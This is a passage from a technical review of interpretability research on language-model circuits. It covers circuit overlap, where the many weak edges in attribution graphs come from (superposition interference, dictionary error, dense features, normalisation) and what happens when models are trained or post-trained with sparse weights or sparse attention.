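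Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation. Their results suggest that these mechanisms don't work independently. When they removed the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about what guessing between two names would give. The second circuit can do the task on its own, but the remaining edges can't do it alongside the rest of the network. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are necessary, or the rest of the network interferes.

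The circuits also have more edges common to all of them than the low overlap suggests. In 20 searches from different random starting points, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, or 11 with the penalty on reuse. Twenty unrelated circuits that each contain 3 per cent of the network's edges would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 edges alone gave an accuracy of over 90 per cent.

Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 edges to three, which still produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. No edge reaches the head's queries or keys, so the words can't affect where it attends. The head can still respond to how often each name occurs, and the wrong name occurs twice. If it lowers a name's score for each occurrence, it lowers the wrong name's score more.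 The three edges may therefore solve the task by counting names, which may not be how the full model solves it.

Tests on the full model support this doubt. Removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. If the edges mattered only as a chain, removing one would do as much damage as removing all three. So they must do something else in the full model that the three-edge circuit doesn't show.

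Circuits overlap more when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to pick the right name with circuits trained to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The least similar pair of name-picking circuits shared 6 per cent of the edges found in either circuit, compared with 34 per cent for the least similar pair of probability-matching circuits. The probability-matching circuits were also larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320. Some of the variety therefore comes from the narrow training target, since many different sets of edges can rank one name above another.

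Repeated searches can produce even more similar results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, using three random seeds and different subsets of the data. The resulting circuits overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent. This shows that the method is reliable but not that the circuit is unique, because nothing in the searches steered them away from edges the others had found.

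## Where do the many weak connections come from?

Most of the graphs in the earlier sections have many weak edges. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often keeps tens of thousands of edges, and GPT-2 small needed at least as many between neighbouring layers. These edges are evidence against sparse interaction only if the network's computation depends on them. They might instead be a side effect of packing many features into few dimensions, or of describing the network with a poor dictionary. The table lists four possible sources and what we should expect to see from each.

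| Possible source of weak edges | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Interference between features in superposition | Many edges join unrelated features, and removing them costs nothing or even helps |
| Failures of the dictionary | Better features have fewer weak edges, and there are none where no dictionary is needed |
| Many small contributions | Removing one edge does almost nothing, but removing many together does damage |
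| Operations that couple everything, such as normalisation | The edges disappear when researchers freeze the operation |

Several of these causes can operate in the same network. The best evidence comes from a one-layer language model, in which researchers could remove most of the weak connections with almost no loss in performance. But tens of millions of the remaining weak connections seemed to help a little.

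### Interference between features

Interference alone can make a graph look dense. The weight of an edge between transcoder features, for example, is the dot product of one feature's output direction and another's input direction. If these directions were random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the dot products would average zero, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. About 0.56 per cent of them would be larger than 0.1 in magnitude. With a dictionary of 24,576 features (32 per dimension), each target feature would therefore have about 138 spurious edges above that threshold, and the whole graph would have about 3.4 million.

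On any one input, nearly all of these edges are idle because their source features are inactive. If 32 features are active, each target receives an average of 32 × 0.0056, or about 0.2, spurious edges above the threshold, and roughly five targets in six receive none. A network can therefore look dense over all inputs but sparse on each one, even if none of these edges has a purpose.

The smaller overlaps still add up. If each of the 32 features has an activation of 1, their combined interference at a target is typically √32 × 0.036, or about 0.2. This interference would often switch on a target with a threshold of 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.8 it would switch on only about one of the 24,576 targets. A nonlinearity can therefore remove most of the interference, provided the real signals are strong enough to pass the threshold.

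All of this assumes random directions, but training doesn't choose them at random. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network on two sets of 100 features that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. The worst overlaps were therefore between features that are never active together, where they do little harm. This kind of arrangement makes the contrast between all inputs and one input even greater than random directions do. Related features might have the opposite effect if they have similar directions and are often active together.

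Olah and colleagues at Anthropic define an interference weight in two ways. It can be the difference between the observed weight and the one an ideal network without superposition would have, or it can be a weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss.

In their simplest example, a network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and recovers them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the other 9,900 weights are interference. When Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random seeds, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests a way to filter out the interference weights. But in a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues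 describe all these results as very preliminary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a clear example from a trained one-layer transformer language model continuing the text "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse. It connects an input token to an output token, so the result doesn't depend on any dictionary.

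Most such weights have almost no effect because the token they promote is already very unlikely. The median weight from "IN" to an output token is about a third as large as the largest one, but the median effect on the predictions is 10,000 times smaller than the largest.

### Can a network compute despite the interference?

Theoretical work suggests that a layer can compute on features in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer whose inputs are features in superposition, each either present or absent. The layer computes whether both features in a pair are present, for many more pairs than it has neurons, and its outputs are also in superposition.

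Simply stacking such layers would let noise build up, so Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers. A network of width d can then emulate a sparse circuit of logic gates with a width of about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly 21,000 for d = 768. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove limits on how efficiently a network can compute many features in parallel.

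In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel extend the idea from logic gates to whole networks. They compress many small networks into a large one and find that how many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. A reader's calculation in the comments under the post shows that most of the terms reaching a neuron in the large network are noise from other circuits. These terms point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows much more slowly than their number.

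The first version of this construction was wrong for deep networks because the errors grow too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this in a revised version. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the theory with an MLP whose weights were written by hand. According to a comment under the post, the construction works in some conditions, but those conditions leave little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

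These results support the idea that a small dense network can simulate a larger sparse one. But they are existence proofs, and training may produce a different solution. *Compressed Computation: Dense Circuits in a Toy Model of the Universal-AND Problem* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally use sparse weights to keep irrelevant inputs away from each neuron, but reports dense circuits in its own toy model of the task with pairs of features. If language models compute in a similar way, some of their weak connections are part of the algorithm.

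### What the dictionary misses

If a dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's activity and all its edges end up in the error term. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to estimate how much of the error has this cause in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose an activation vector is a·u + b·v, where u and v are perpendicular directions, and the dictionary contains only u. The error is b·v, the projection of the activation onto v, so missing features of this kind leave an error that is a linear function of the activation.

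Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. The maps explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error vector. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

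With larger dictionaries, the linear part of the error shrank. In middle layers, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did. Engels and colleagues tried several ways to reduce or explain it:

- They trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable.
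- They used a better procedure to choose the active features. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.
- They predicted the error from the SAE features of the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream. These explained at most about 10 per cent of the total error.

Both parts of the error affected the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so later layers use what the dictionary misses. A graph that leaves out the error terms will therefore look sparser than the computation is.

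One possible reason for the constant part is that activations contain a dense component, which no sparse dictionary can fully capture. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when variation is spread evenly over n directions, an SAE with k active features can recover at most about (k log n)/n of it. Ignoring constant factors, 32 active features could recover 28 per cent of such variation in 768 directions, but only 6.5 per cent in 4,096. The rest ends up in the error term. It is uncertain whether real activations contain such a component. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a proposed explanation that nobody has yet confirmed by identifying the component.

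Even a perfect reconstruction can produce misleading edges. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along a single direction v. An SAE could represent them with one feature for each sign. But infinitely many other dictionaries also reconstruct them perfectly, including pairs of dictionaries with almost no overlap between their features. For example, a dictionary might contain two features that each point mostly along an unrelated direction u:

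d₁ = 0.17v + 0.98u and d₂ = 0.17v − 0.98u

To represent an activation of size 1 along v, both features need an activation of about 2.9, and their components along u cancel. Ablating one feature leaves a component of about 2.9 along u, although the network's own activation has none. Both features therefore seem to have strong effects on everything that reads from u, so the single variable v gets many edges that the network doesn't use.

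### Features that are active on many inputs

The interference calculation assumed that each feature is rarely active, on 0.13 per cent of tokens on average. Some SAE features are active on 30 per cent or more, so their edges are active over 200 times as often. These dense features could be a flaw of the dictionary, or they could reflect real variables in the model that matter nearly all the time.

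Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions spanned by all features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, then trained a new SAE on what was left of the model's activations. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, dense ones appeared as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Dense features also persisted with longer training.

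This is good evidence that the density comes from the model's activations, but it doesn't show that the SAE divides them into the right variables. Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the dictionary uses two features for what is probably one variable. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the other dense features are mixtures of several sparse ones. They could explain less than half of the dense features they found.

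Many of the features that could be explained are active for obvious reasons. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to almost every prediction. Others promote all next tokens that begin with a certain letter.

A third group consists of pairs of features with no fixed meaning. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues increased the activity of one feature in a pair and asked a language model which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. If a feature's meaning depends on the text, a fixed list of its edges can't fully explain what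 it does.

### Operations that couple everything

Gemma 2 uses a form of normalisation called RMSNorm, which divides each entry of the activation vector by the root mean square r of all n entries. If y_i = x_i/r, the derivative of one output with respect to a different input is

∂y_i/∂x_j = −y_i y_j/(n r)

The derivative of an output with respect to its own input is about 1/r. Since the outputs have a typical size of 1, each cross-connection is about 1/n as strong as the direct one, or roughly 0.13 per cent for 768 dimensions. These edges form a dense tail with a simple structure, because every edge passes through the single number r. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues could remove most such edges from their GPT-2 graphs by making the variance a separate feature.

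The model can also use this coupling. Sun and colleagues found dense features that read unusually strongly from the ten directions with the least direct influence on the next token. These made up 40 per cent of all dense features in layer 25. Ablating one pair made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed, so it mostly passes through normalisation. Activity in these directions probably increases r, which shrinks the scores of all tokens and makes their probabilities more equal. Such a feature has a simple effect, even though it influences every output token.

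Normalisation can't be the main source of weak edges everywhere, because attribution graphs freeze it and the virtual weights between their features are still dense.

### What happens when researchers remove the tail?

Turner and colleagues studied a single-layer model with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation layers. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features plus an error term, then multiplied out the weight matrices to get a virtual weight for every possible connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, 331 million in total.

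They ranked the weights by how much each one changes the model's predictions. For a weight w from a source with activation s to an output token with probability p, the score is

½ w² × (the average of s² p(1 − p))

A weight that promotes a token with a probability near zero gets a very low score, however large the weight is. Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the lowest score upward:

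| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Training had lowered the model's loss from 8.32, the value for uniform guessing, to 3.38. A rise of 0.07 undoes only about 1.4 per cent of that improvement. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Even with the better ranking, performance was much worse when only 1 per cent of the weights were left, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

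To see whether weak weights help or harm, Turner and colleagues drew a random sample of 7,765 and measured how removing each one changed the loss, averaged over a billion tokens. About 48 per cent helped, which is close to what pure noise would produce. But tens of per cent still helped when they counted only statistically clear effects, and the total benefit of the helpful weights was 13 times the total harm of the others.

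The benefit is concentrated in relatively few weights. About 2.4 per cent of all weights would account for 90 per cent of the benefit, but reaching 99 per cent would require 13.6 per cent of the weights, or 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of individual weights and ignore interactions between weights. Some of the harmful weights might have disappeared with more training, since the model's loss was still falling when training ended.

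In this model, the tail of weak connections contains both interference and small contributions that matter together. Normalisation can't explain the tail, and the weights from input tokens to output tokens show that interference occurs even without a dictionary. The experiment doesn't establish how common each source is in a large model, where measuring the effect of every weight on the loss would take far too much compute.

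Experiments on larger models usually remove weak edges and weak nodes together, which makes the results harder to interpret. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image-generating diffusion models. Pruning left about a tenth of the edges and raised the average relative error of the attributions by only about 4 percentage points. But it also reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 2.4, which by itself would reduce the number of possible edges by a factor of almost 6. Most of the missing edges may therefore have disappeared along with their nodes.

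Measuring how the damage grows as more weak edges are removed could help distinguish interference from small useful contributions. If 400 edges each contribute 0.01 with random signs, their total is typically about 0.2, but if they all support the same answer, it is 4. The weight parts that Bushnaq and colleagues classed as unnecessary look more like the random case, since weakening them at random did much less damage than weakening them in the worst combination. However, real mechanisms can also cancel, as when one part promotes a word and another suppresses it.

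Small contributions are even harder to distinguish from the effects of a poor choice of units. Suppose the model has learned that French words tend to follow French words, and its vocabulary contains 500 French tokens. Written as weights between pairs of tokens, this rule takes 250,000 connections, all weak but useful. With a single feature for French between the inputs and the outputs, it takes 1,000. Turner and colleagues suspect something similar in their model, which may sort tokens by language or part of speech. They expect that a better choice of units would remove more connections from the graph than any further improvement in how they rank the weights would.

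## What happens when a network is made to have few connections?

Researchers can test whether language models need their many weak connections by forcing most connections to zero, either during training or in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well, but the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Removing most attention between tokens in existing models has taken much less compute, although the retrained models attend to largely different tokens.

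### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The share of weights they keep usually falls over the first half of training and then stays fixed.

The models are similar to GPT-2 and learn from Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. Gao and colleagues also limit the activations, so that about a quarter at each site are nonzero. One part is still dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store these simple statistics.

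When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a neuron with 2,048 possible inputs keeps only a few of them, and they are the same for every text. The units are the network's own neurons and channels, so there is no dictionary and no error term. Leo Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the advantage over Jacobian SAEs is being sure that the interactions are sparse and include no interference weights.

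### How much smaller are the circuits?

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

To find a circuit, they train an on-off switch for each node, with a loss that combines task error and the number of nodes left on. They look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They fix each node outside the circuit at its mean over general training text, whereas the verb agreement experiments used the mean over the task's own prompts. The circuit therefore has to do more of the computation itself.

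Removing the circuits from the full sparse models also severely harmed performance. But the 16-fold difference is an average over the tasks, and part of it may come from counting edges after pruning nodes. If 40 nodes feed 40 others, a dense model has 1,600 edges between them. A sparse model with the same number of nodes might have 100, which is also a 16-fold difference.

Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because the model has more possible connections to choose from and each neuron keeps fewer. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists unstable training and poor scalability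 as the method's main limitations.

A network can have small circuits without having sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only eight can be active at a time, but each neuron keeps all its input and output weights. For 14 of 15 predictions, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons that gave the right token at least 95 per cent of its original probability. The median was 12 neurons. These sizes are less striking given that at most 40 neurons are active on any token. According to a formula they fitted to 35 models, cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLPs 2.3 times as wide compensates for this.

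### How one model closes a quotation mark

One of the tasks is to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit with 12 nodes and nine edges that does this almost perfectly:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
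2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, which it copies to the last token. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

Suppose the first neuron produces a key of 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the query is 5. The attention scores are then 5 and 0, and the opening mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94 per cent, of the attention. If the second neuron's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94.

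Gao and colleagues found that holding the head's query constant on general training text raised the loss by 0.000026, while zeroing the head's output raised it by 0.000147. The simple description therefore covers most, but not all, of what the head contributes on this text.

They spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. For each one, they also counted all the edges that connect its main components to the rest of the network, including edges the task doesn't use:

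| Task | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation mark | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Remembering a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The quotation circuit uses only nine of its 41 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that people could understand it without knowing the task in advance, but they expect the other two circuits to be difficult to understand this way. Even with so few weights, a unit can have many more connections than it uses in one circuit.

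The bracket circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the unpruned model closed nested lists wrongly when they were long. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also use some kind of average.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

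Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks. On a third, only some sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The advantage therefore does not come only from counting edges.

But the pruning method also found circuits for a nonsensical task. Drori required the circuit to predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, in sentences that would naturally continue with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the real pronoun task took about ten nodes. The model had no reason to learn this rule, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

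In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time.

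Drori set ablated nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means, as Gao and colleagues did. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task might need about 100 nodes. Normalisation also made the circuits misleadingly small. With most nodes off, the activations shrink, and the final normalisation step then amplifies whatever remains. Circuits became much larger when Drori held the normalisation divisors at their original values. Drori attributes these problems to the pruning method rather than to sparse training, and suggests checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a more faithful method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which each ablated node takes values from random training text instead of its mean.

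Researchers can also test sparse models without pruning them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing where each weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule also held up on new text.

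About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed the test in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5 per cent in Drori's dense model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M. Sparse training makes a weight much more likely to have a simple role, but most of a sparse model's nonzero weights still fail the test. Drori's dense model also has about 50 times as many nonzero weights as the sparse one, so it has roughly eight times as many interpretable weights, though they are much harder to find among the others.

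### Removing connections after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made existing models attend to fewer tokens. Their edges connect pairs of tokens within an attention head, not features, and the weights stay dense. Every edge gets a gate that is open with probability σ(q·k), where q and k are the head's query and key vectors and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a target:

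| Model | Attention edges kept | Original loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible edges in a 64-token text, so 0.22 per cent is about five edges. But the gates depend on the text, so this is only sparsity on one input at a time.

Extra training might have lowered the original models' loss too, but they had none, so the table may understate how much sparsity raises loss. A preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 1B avoids this problem because Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4 per cent of its attention edges and had a comparable loss. The two versions scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other on two tests of finding information in long texts.

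Circuits that explained 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer had 5 to 97 times fewer attention edges in the sparse models. The overall reduction was larger, at more than 200-fold in both models. Attribution graphs also became simpler. Each edge between transcoder features passed through 3.4 times fewer attention heads on average, which makes it easier to see how one feature influences another.

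In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximate a trained weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices. They minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over typical inputs h, while limiting the number of nonzero entries in A and B. This puts new units between the layer's inputs and outputs, each with few connections on either side, much as a single unit for French could replace many connections between pairs of words.

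They report that their circuits usually needed fewer edges than circuits from transcoders or a version of VPD to reach the same loss, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Most of these tests replaced a single matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they had to retrain the nonzero entries because the errors accumulated. A replacement that fits well on typical inputs could still miss connections that matter only for rare text. Applying the method to matrices with shuffled entries would help show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

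### Do ordinary networks need their dense connections?

Zeroing more weights in a network of fixed size made its predictions worse, which suggests that the extra connections help, at least at a given width. The 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute is weaker evidence. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 may do 1,000 multiplications for every one that uses a nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues also say that many neurons die during training and that better optimisation could reduce the compute needed.

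Extra width makes up for missing connections, which fits the conjecture that dense networks simulate wider, sparse ones. This is not strong support, because a wider network is more flexible anyway. Comparing the number of nonzero weights in sparse and dense models at equal loss would be more informative. If the sparse model needed far more, dense connections would be doing something that sparse ones cannot do as efficiently.

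The small rise in loss shows that a model can do nearly as well with very few attention edges, but not that the original model ignored the others. Draye and colleagues say that keeping only each token's strongest few edges, without retraining, breaks a model. In GPT-2, the most important heads for two tasks before and after sparse training overlapped by 40 to 50 per cent. Individual attention edges overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The researchers conclude that training reorganised the computation rather than just removing unimportant edges.

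Some of the lost edges may have served little purpose in the original network. An ordinary attention head must divide all its attention among the available tokens, even when it has nothing useful to copy. Heads in GPT-2's later layers direct much of their attention to the first token, and this practically disappeared once gates allowed heads to attend to nothing.

To connect sparse models to ordinary ones more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. They also trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the dense model's predictions. Each sparse layer therefore has to do roughly the same job as its dense counterpart, but it can do so differently.

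They tested the bridges on two tasks in four-layer models. In the first, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In the second, a similar change to a channel that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model represents the same information in a form the bridge can reach, but not that it computes this information through similarly few connections.
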